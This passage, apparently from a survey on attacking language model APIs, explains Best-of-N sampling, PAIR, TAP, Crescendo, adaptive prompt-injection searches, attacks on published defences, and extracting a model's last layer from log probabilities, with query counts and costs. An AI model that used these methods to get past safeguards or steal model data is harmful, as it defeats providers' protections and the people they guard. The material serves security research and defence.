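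Extending the line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100,000 tries gives a success rate of about 88%, but extrapolating that far is riskier. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not constant. In Biroli's model, the success probabilities near zero thin out faster than a power law requires, so the exponent slowly grows with the number of tries and a straight-line forecast is too low. This fits the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Biroli fitted the model on up to 100 tries and predicted results at 10,000, but only for open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an API customer cannot do.

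A test set can also run out of hard requests. In the imaginary test set above, −log(success rate) roughly halves at each of the first two tenfold steps and then falls by three quarters, because no request has less than a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. Other researchers have reported that the success rate rises faster at large budgets, and Biroli thinks this effect could explain it.

The power law also can't show whether every request would eventually succeed, because the formula approaches 100% whatever data it is fitted to. Hughes and colleagues suggest that every request might, but call for tests with many more tries. After 10,000 tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had still not complied with 35 of the 159 requests. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per try would fail 10,000 times in a row 99% of the time, so a test of that length usually can't distinguish it from a request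 that could never succeed.

### Time and price

Since no version depends on an earlier reply, the whole attack fits into one adaptive round. At ten seconds per reply, 10,000 tries take about 28 hours one after another, or 17 minutes if the attacker sends 100 at a time. A batch API with a 24-hour limit would finish them within a day. Slowing down each reply would do little to stop this attacker unless the provider also limited how many requests could run at once.

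The attacker does use feedback to decide when to stop, and this affects the price. Suppose p is 0.1% and the attacker is willing to make up to 3,000 tries. Sending them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs about 950 tries on average. Sending all 3,000 in one half-price batch costs the same as 1,500 tries at the normal price. Sending half-price batches of 500 and stopping after the first one that contains a success costs the same as about 600 normal-price tries on average, so an attacker who can wait up to six days for six batches can save money.

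For many requests, the early tries are by far the best value. Hughes and colleagues estimated that the first 100 tries on GPT-4o cost about $9 and succeeded on 49% of requests, and that raising the success rate to 89% cost another $857. With the cheapest models, grading the responses accounted for 95% of the cost, so an attacker with a cheaper way to recognise success would pay much less.

Current prices don't rule out large numbers of tries either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each request and each refusal took 100 tokens, 10,000 tries would cost $48. Long reasoning before each refusal would raise the cost, and all of the tries might fail.

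An attacker can save more money by improving the prompt than by getting any discount. Hughes and colleagues cut the number of tries needed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than twentyfold by combining Best-of-N with a long prompt full of examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests. Researchers have since used Best-of-N to help extract books from commercial models.

An attack can be effective even against recent models without adapting to refusals. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared several attacks on Claude Fable 5.1. The most effective attack, which was also the cheapest, wraps the request in a persuasive argument and never revises it after a refusal.

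Batch prediction blocks this attack only in some cases. It stops an outsider who gets only one try per night, but a spammer can put 10,000 versions of a message into one night's mail. If the filter lets one through, that message reaches its target even if the spammer never finds out. Hiding the results stops only attackers who must see them to benefit, such as someone who wants a forbidden answer.

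### Success by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Many of these figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. Prompt injection requires more than query access, but repeated attempts affect its success rate in the same way.

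According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan found that one very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the repetition formula would give 38% for 10 attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for 100, which is much too high, probably because the remaining targets were the hard ones.

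The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

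Newer models have resisted prompt injection better. Citing Anthropic's system card of July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But a model that resists hidden instructions better doesn't necessarily refuse openly harmful requests more often. In the same card's tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated.

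Even with a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, a persistent attacker's success rate could vary widely. After 1,000 attempts, it could still be about 2% if the successes all came from a few vulnerable targets, but it would be 74% if every target were equally vulnerable. Testing which case applies requires more attempts on each target.

A defence that stops more individual attempts can still let attackers succeed on more requests when they try repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on the open model Gemma 2 9B. The first stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the second 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, attackers had succeeded on at least 12 of 100 requests against the first and 10 against the second. The second defence's more frequent failures were concentrated on a few requests.

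## One model rewriting prompts to defeat another

A Best-of-N attacker uses a refusal only as a sign that the prompt failed. A person would usually read the refusal, guess what caused it and reword the request. In 2023 researchers began to automate this approach too, using a second language model.

### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt that might obtain a particular forbidden answer, and the target model replies. A judge model then reads both and assesses whether the reply contains that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and writes a new prompt.

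The attacker model's input includes all its earlier attempts. The target receives each prompt in a fresh conversation, with no sign that the same person has just made the same request in other words. A provider that compares queries might notice the pattern, since every attempt is a variation on one request.

For each forbidden request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel and stopped each one after three prompts, which limited the attack to 90 queries. Because the searches are independent, the whole attack takes three adaptive rounds. Those rounds would take half a minute against a chatbot that replies in ten seconds, or three nights against a nightly batch job, provided the attacker could read the results.

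Chao and colleagues tried 100 requests on each of seven models, all now long out of date. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests with GPT-4, 73% with Gemini Pro and 88% with Vicuna, a small open model. It succeeded on only 4% with a small Llama 2 model and none with Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average. An earlier attack that used the target's parameters to tune a string of meaningless characters needed about 256,000.

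The average of 23.7 queries counts only the successes. If each of the 52 failed requests to GPT-4 used its full 90 queries, the attacker made about 120 queries per success.

The judge also makes mistakes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, because it rarely counted a harmless reply as a jailbreak. It wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless examples but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, as determined by the majority view of three human experts. PAIR's true success rates may therefore have been higher than reported, and some searches probably continued after they had succeeded.

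### Branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2024), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). PAIR revises one prompt into one new prompt. TAP revises each prompt in four different ways and follows several lines of attack at once, in four steps:

1. The attacker model writes four new versions of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model deletes versions that have drifted off topic and no longer ask for the forbidden information.
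3. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If nothing has succeeded, TAP keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts again.

The search stops after ten rounds. If the evaluator never deleted anything in the second step, the target would receive 4 prompts in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight, or 340 in all. In practice, deleting off-topic prompts avoids many of those queries. Each deleted prompt uses only a few calls to the attacker's own models, which nobody limits.

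Mehrotra and colleagues tested both methods on 50 requests. Their query counts, unlike those of Chao and colleagues, include the failed attacks.

| Target | PAIR: success (mean queries) | TAP: success (mean queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
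| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

GPT-4 scored these tests, and when the researchers checked it, it had wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes, so the success rates for both methods are probably somewhat too high. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded more often but used twice as many queries, so that row doesn't show that TAP was more efficient.

Removing branching from TAP lowered its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Removing only the off-topic check lowered the rate to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. The success rate probably fell because off-topic prompts took up some of the ten places and pushed out useful ones.

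A safety classifier did little to stop TAP. When Mehrotra and colleagues put Llama Guard between GPT-4o and the attacker, so that a blocked answer came back as a standard refusal, TAP still succeeded on 96% of requests, though it needed 50 queries on average, up from 16 without the classifier.

A comparison by He and colleagues showed that this kind of search can lose its advantage over random sampling when the attacker can make many queries.

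### Escalation within one conversation

PAIR and TAP look for a single message that works. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that spreads the request over a conversation. It opens with a harmless general question on a related subject. Each later message refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for a little more, until the model writes what it would have refused if asked directly. When the model refuses, the attacker deletes that message from the conversation, as many chat windows allow, and rewords it.

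Much of the attack's success comes from the target model's own replies. Russinovich and colleagues measured this on Llama 2 70B with a three-message conversation meant to elicit a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the model's reply would begin with "Sure". That probability was 99.9% after both earlier messages and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to the model's own text.

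They also automated the attack, with GPT-4 writing the messages, and allowed up to ten rounds per conversation and ten conversations per request. On the same 50 requests that Mehrotra and colleagues used, 56.2% of conversations succeeded against GPT-4, and at least one of the ten succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests. Against Gemini Pro, 82.6% of conversations succeeded, with at least one success for every request. In their tests, PAIR succeeded in 40% of runs on GPT-4 and 33% on Gemini Pro.

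A filter that checks each user message separately will find little to block in this attack, but one that reads the model's replies may still catch the forbidden text. In two of the researchers' manual tests on Google's Gemini, the model wrote the forbidden text and the chat product's output filter then blocked it. The same attack worked through the API, where they could run the model without that filter.

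Defences that hold against single messages can also fail in a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested circuit breakers, the defence meant to interrupt harmful processing inside the model. In earlier work, a range of single-message attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% against this defence. An automated Crescendo attack had a measured success rate of 54.2%, although the model that graded it did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

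Part of this gap may be due to the number of tries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a multi-turn attack can score higher because it has better prompts, better rules for when to retry or change direction, or a longer search. *MultiBreak* (2026) reduced this problem by giving single messages and conversations one attempt each at the same harmful goals. The conversations still exposed more failures, but that result depends on the quality of the single messages, which another program had generated.

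### Microsoft's limit on Bing Chat

Microsoft once limited the length of conversations directly, though not because of jailbreaks. In February 2023 it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to early users, and some of their long conversations went badly wrong. *Bing Unbound*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. According to Search Engine Journal, these problems tended to appear in sessions of 15 or more questions.

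On 17 February Microsoft capped the chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context of the old one.

Microsoft argued that few people would notice the five-turn limit, since the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But people with longer tasks, such as refining a travel plan or a piece of writing, had to explain them again from the beginning after every fifth reply.

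Microsoft raised the caps to 6 turns per session and 60 per day on 21 February, four days after introducing them, according to *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023). The company had already said it would explore further increases.

The session cap would have ruled out a ten-turn Crescendo conversation but not a three-turn one. It would have done nothing against PAIR, which starts a new conversation for every prompt. Under the daily cap of 50 turns, one account would have needed two days for PAIR's 90 queries and 200 days for 10,000 Best-of-N tries. But PAIR's successful attacks on GPT-4 averaged about 24 queries, which would have fitted into a single day, and an attacker with several accounts could have gone faster.

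### One round and fifteen rounds

Newer models are harder targets, but a test that gives the attacker only one message can make them look almost invulnerable. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which a model does an office task and an attacker controls part of what the model reads. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context. More than half of the scenarios are prompt injections, but the search works the same way as PAIR. The attacker model sees its earlier attempts, the replies and the scoring, while the defending model starts afresh each round.

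Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing was run five times on every scenario, for a total of 945 runs. A run ended at the first success or after 15 rounds. The table shows the share of runs that had succeeded by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
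| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Each row scores the same recorded runs by the same rules, but after a different number of rounds. Success was still rising at round 15, the limit Jain and colleagues chose to save computing. Their conference abstract gives slightly different figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Repetition alone would produce some of this increase, since more rounds mean more tries. Over all 945 runs, 0.3% succeeded in the first round. If later rounds had been no better than the first, at most about 5% would have succeeded by the fifteenth, but 11.4% did. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on only three first-round successes.

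A separate experiment on three of the scenarios tested the effect of memory. Attacker models that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, while those without this history succeeded in none, though they also had 15 tries. Reading the replies probably explains much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because a model that can't see its earlier prompts may keep writing similar ones.

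Memory also helped the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell further, to 14.8%, when the attacker's instructions were also rewritten for a continuing conversation. This seems to conflict with Crescendo, in which a long conversation helps the attacker, possibly because Crescendo deletes refused messages, while these defenders could still see the failed attempts. If so, an option to edit old messages or open a clean session is useful to an attacker, and Bing's clearing of the context after five turns would have helped PAIR slightly.

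Results also varied widely between tasks, which the overall rates don't show. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, forged reviewer scores got a weak paper past Gemini in 47 of 60 runs and past Opus in none. Opus leaked the previous user's password in 38 of 60 runs, compared with 12 for Gemini. In another set of tests, adding a paragraph that told the models to distrust later additions to a document stopped every paper attack but did not change the number of password leaks.

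Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful runs and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had defeated, but in only 12% against the other two models. A developer who tested a new model with prompts that had defeated another developer's model could therefore find that few of them worked, even if an attacker could defeat the new model by starting a fresh search.

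### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues argued more broadly against fixed test sets. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The defences fall into four groups. The first adds instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. The second trains the model on examples of attacks. The third puts a separate detector in front of the model. The fourth relies on a secret, such as a hidden key that the model should repeat unless it has followed an injected instruction instead.

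Nasr and colleagues could choose whichever attack suited the defence. One was an automated search that, like TAP, selected promising prompts and had a language model revise them, for up to 800 queries. Against the detectors, the search also received their verdicts and confidence scores. Another gave an attacker model a description of the defence, then used reinforcement learning to retrain it on its successes and failures. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who didn't know which defences they were facing.

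| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Added instructions (3 defences) | above 95% on each |
| Training on attacks (3) | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors (4) | above 90% on three, 71% on the fourth |
| Secret information (2) | 95% on one; the other failed in every case |

MELON, one of the secret-based defences, runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. The search beat it 76% of the time without details of this design. When the attacker model had those details, it wrote injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

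Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why fixed test sets overstate safety. First, the sets are small and developers often train or tune their defences on similar examples, so a good score may only show that a defence works against familiar attacks. Second, real attackers keep inventing new ones. The results for GPT-5 Mini illustrate the second reason: the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases, although the standard injection from a public benchmark never worked, even with no added defence.

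The headline success rates don't hold in every case. With one of the prompting defences in place, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 47% of the time, compared with 99% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defence that doesn't guarantee protection can still make a resistant model harder to attack.

### Whether ordinary attackers could do this

The main objection to these results is that few real attackers have the computing power that Nasr and colleagues assume. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues that how much a vulnerability matters in practice depends on realistic budgets and incentives, and that researchers should distinguish possible attacks from feasible ones. It proposes reporting the risk of a jailbreak as a function of the computation spent on it. Luo and Han likewise give every attack in a category the same number of queries.

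The query counts weaken this objection for the automated search. Across seven defences and four models, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, roughly the same scale as PAIR. These medians exclude cases where 800 queries were not enough. The search also relied on a strong commercial model to write its prompts, but anyone can rent such a model and afford a hundred queries.

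The contest gives the objection more support. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the search succeeded on 69%, while the participants together succeeded on all of them. But most individual attempts failed. In a test of MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. At those rates, an average participant would need about 9 tries to succeed without MELON and 250 with it. With MELON in place, a provider that banned accounts after a few dozen suspicious requests could stop many casual attackers, although the best attackers would still get through.

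With a detector called PromptGuard, the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The participants probably put different amounts of skill and effort into attacking the two versions, which makes the MELON figures uncertain too.

The objection is strongest against the reinforcement-learning attacks, which produced the results for both jailbreak defences. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request, and they started from a private model with no safety training. Their scoring also used the probability that the target assigned to the forbidden text, which an attacker who sees only finished replies cannot observe.

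## Probability scores returned by an API

Along with the text, some APIs return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each step. Developers use these scores to judge the model's confidence. An attacker can use them to see whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding, and to calculate numbers inside the model.

### Copying a model from its confidence values

Attacks that use scores like these predate chatbots. By 2016, Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller company BigML had services that trained a predictive model on a customer's data and answered queries through an API. The services returned each label, such as "good credit risk", with a confidence value. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used those values to copy the models.

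Their simplest attack was on logistic regression. This kind of model multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

Taking the logarithm of the odds recovers w·x + β, so each answer gives the attacker one linear equation. The model has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

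Suppose a logistic regression model has a single input x and returns 26.9% when x is 0 and 88.1% when x is 1. The log odds are −1 and 2, so the constant is −1 and the weight is 3, and the attacker can calculate the probability for any x. If the API returned only labels, the same two queries would show that the label changes somewhere between 0 and 1. Ten more queries, each halving the interval, would locate the change to within a thousandth, but no number of labels would show how steeply the probability rises.

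Tramèr and colleagues trained their own models on Amazon and BigML to attack. They copied two logistic regression models on Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries, in 70 and 149 seconds. Copying two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and they used the confidence values to recognise which branch each case had followed. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's basic rates, copying the larger tree would have cost between 40 cents and $20.

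Attacks that used labels alone still produced copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probability scores. One of the label-only attacks extended an algorithm by Lowd and Meek.

The attack on logistic regression also needs only one round of queries, because the attacker can choose all the inputs in advance. The services accepted batches of queries, so answering slowly would not have protected them. Leaked spam scores gave Pearce and Landers the same advantage over Proofpoint.

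### Searching for a compliant opening

Nobody knows how to solve for all the parameters of a large language model in this way, but an attacker can still use the scores to guide attempts to get a forbidden answer.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a forbidden request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. An attacker changes a few characters in the prompt, and the probability doubles. Someone who saw only the replies would need tens of thousands of them to notice. If the API returns log probabilities, the attacker can see after a single query that the value for "Sure" has risen from −9.2 to −8.5. The attacker keeps the change and tries another. After 13 doublings, the model begins with "Sure" 82% of the time.

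Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used this kind of search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They wrote a prompt template, sometimes adapting it to the target model, and added a short string of tokens after the request. At each step, their program randomly changed a few neighbouring tokens in the string and kept the change only if it raised the log probability of "Sure" as the first token of the response. The program could take up to 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times.

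A good template matters here because an API usually returns scores for only the few most likely tokens. If "Sure" isn't among them, the attacker can't see whether a change has helped.

The researchers tested 50 forbidden requests and used GPT-4 to judge whether each full reply gave the forbidden answer. On Llama 2 7B, the small open model on which 96% of TAP's attacks had failed, the template alone never worked. Adding the search raised the success rate to 50%. It reached 100% when the search for a difficult request started from a string that had already worked on an easier one. The same combination, with a template adapted to the model, succeeded on every request to GPT-4o.

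These models are all old now. Two of the other results show that an attacker doesn't always need scores from the target. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without any search, although the researchers had used that model's log probabilities to choose the template's rules. Anthropic's Claude models returned no log probabilities, but the API let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, so the researchers supplied a compliant opening. GPT-4 judged this successful on every request to five models, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though about 20% of its judgements on Claude 2.1 were false positives.

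In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) attempted the harder task of making the target model output a particular harmful string exactly, which could matter if another program acts on the output. They searched for a prompt that would raise the probability of the whole string. At each step, they used a small open model, Mistral 7B, to evaluate 8,192 possible changes and sent only the 32 most promising to the target.

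A search for effective prompts got GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, to produce 79.6% of 574 target strings with a spending limit of 10 cents per string, and 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The search accounts for only part of this success, since the starting prompts had already produced 28% of the strings. The success rate was 97.9% for strings of 20 tokens or fewer and dropped sharply for longer ones.

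Hayase and colleagues used a similar search to get harmful text past OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier that developers can query. They succeeded nearly 100% of the time without having a moderation model of their own to practise on.

Each step of these searches needs a new round of queries based on earlier results, which copying a logistic regression model does not. If the model ran only as a nightly batch job, 10,000 steps would take about 27 years, even if the attacker could see the scores each morning.

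### Recovering the last layer of a model

Scores can also reveal how a language model is built. After processing a prompt, the model has a list of d numbers, called its hidden vector h. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token:

z = Wh

Researchers call the scores in z logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. The vocabulary contains far more tokens than there are hidden numbers. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while d, the number of hidden numbers, ranged from 4,096 to 8,192 in the first LLaMA models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes an attack that exploits this difference.

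Suppose a toy model has five tokens, A to E, and d = 2. An attacker sends it three prompts and can see the logits but not W or h.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Third | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

The third row is twice the first row minus the second. Each row's five logits are computed from only two hidden numbers, so every new row will be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the attacker sends. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others, and here it never rises above 2. In general, a stack of more than d logit vectors has rank d, provided that the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. The attacker can therefore find d by adding rows until the rank stops rising.

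The attacker can also recover W from the table, up to a change of coordinates. In every row, C = A + B, D = 2A + B and E = A − B, so the attacker can predict all five logits from the first two. But multiplying W by any invertible d × d matrix G, and h by the inverse of G, leaves every logit unchanged. The attacker therefore recovers WG for some unknown G.

In a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where these values suddenly drop. For five of the six open models they tested, the result was within one of the true dimension. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

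Commercial APIs did not return logits, but OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens to push them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. Within one reply, every log probability differs from its logit by the same amount, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Subtracting the bias then gives the attacker the logits of the four tokens relative to that of the originally most likely token.

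At four tokens per query, collecting the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt. Finding d alone takes fewer queries, because it requires scores for only slightly more than d tokens per prompt.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the layer |
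| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. The queries were cheap because each used only a few tokens, but finding the dimension of each GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million of them. At 1,000 queries a minute, that many would take about four weeks, so a rate limit could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

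Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of about 4,096 for the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. They also showed that once an attacker has a first full set of logit vectors, each new vector takes far fewer queries, which they estimate at 800 instead of 20,000. In a model of that size, about 4,096 known logits would determine the other 96,000 or so, just as A and B determine the other three in the toy model.

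The attack recovers very little of the model. In LLaMA 65B, for example, the corresponding layer contains about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences. Still, OpenAI wanted to keep the hidden dimension secret because it hints at a model's total size, and customers could calculate it using two settings that OpenAI had provided for other purposes.

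### What providers changed

Around September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for tokens in the customer's prompt, so Hayase and colleagues had to reconstruct those scores at greater expense. In March 2024, after researchers disclosed the layer attack, OpenAI stopped the bias setting from affecting the log probabilities it returned, so an attacker could no longer use a bias to reveal an unlikely token's score. Google also changed its API to block the layer attack or make it more expensive.

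This did not hide the information completely, because a bias still affected which token the model produced. An attacker can raise the bias on one token until the model outputs it, and the bias required equals the gap between its logit and the highest logit. In the first row of the toy table, D has the highest logit, 4, and A has 1, so the model outputs A once A's bias exceeds 3. The best version of this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the attacker could combine biases and log probabilities.

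Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote that the March change made attacks like Hayase's ineffective, while Hayase and colleagues wrote that the attack was still possible in May 2024 but would cost much more. Given the method above, Hayase's account seems more accurate. The change also did not affect the simpler search for "Sure", because that search needs no bias. The search worked on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months after the change.

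OpenAI has since removed log probabilities from its strongest models. Its *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support them or let customers set the temperature. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mention log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The guide therefore implies that some of the cheaper models can still return scores.

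Security may not be the main reason. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant points out that none of the company's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, had offered log probabilities. Reasoning also makes the scores harder to interpret. The model may already have settled on an answer in its written reasoning before it starts the reply, so a high probability for the reply's first word may be a poor guide to how often the model would comply.

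*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that customers of Google's Vertex AI service could get log probabilities from Gemini. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists Gemini as returning probabilities for the top 20 tokens, and GPT-5 and Claude as returning none. Availability seems to depend on the version of Gemini. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the scores but the newer 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not.

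In June 2026, OpenAI made moderation scores easier to get by adding an option to receive them for both the prompt and the reply in the same response. The scores help developers filter content, but an attacker could also use them to check whether rewriting a prompt makes the moderation model rate it as less harmful. How much this helps the attacker depends on how closely the model's ratings match those of the classifiers that block requests.

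Removing scores makes some searches much less efficient, but the Claude results show that attackers can look for another method of attack. Some attacks have succeeded when the only signal was whether a request was blocked.

### What legitimate users lose

Google gives three uses for log probabilities: classifying text with a measure of confidence, suggesting words as someone types, and evaluating answers based on retrieved documents. For example, a company that uses a model to sort customers' emails might process emails automatically when the probability of the chosen label is above 95% and pass the rest to its staff. Without the probabilities, it could classify every email five times and check whether the labels agree, but that costs about five times as much and gives a much cruder measure of confidence.

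In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who used log probabilities as confidence scores for the model's labels reports that they disappeared when the model had to answer in a fixed data format. Programs often need a fixed format to read the labels, so the developer had to choose between reliable formatting and confidence scores.

Removing the bias setting would take away a tool that developers use to restrict the words a model may produce or to steer its style without retraining it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* suggests replacing the setting with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack and preserve some of these uses. The paper also considers adding random noise to the logits, which would make the scores less useful to everyone. Another option it considers is limiting how many biased queries a customer can make about one prompt. To enforce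 that limit against someone with several accounts, the provider would have to pool records of its users' queries, which raises privacy concerns.

Customers would also find it harder to check what they are paying for. Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as a useful feature, because the relationships between logits can serve as a model's signature. If a later reply from the toy model had A = 1, B = 2 and C = 5, it would break the rule that C = A + B, and the customer would know that the provider had changed the model, even if the provider hadn't announced an update. A customer could also use this test to check whether a company was passing off someone else's open model as its own.

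Outside auditors also lose information when an API withholds probability scores. To estimate how many queries an attacker would need to extract a protected passage from a model, Liu and colleagues check where each token in the passage ranks among the model's predictions. If every token ranks first, the model will reproduce the passage when it always picks the most likely token. An auditor who receives only text has to generate replies and search them for copied passages, and can miss passages that the model would reproduce only rarely.

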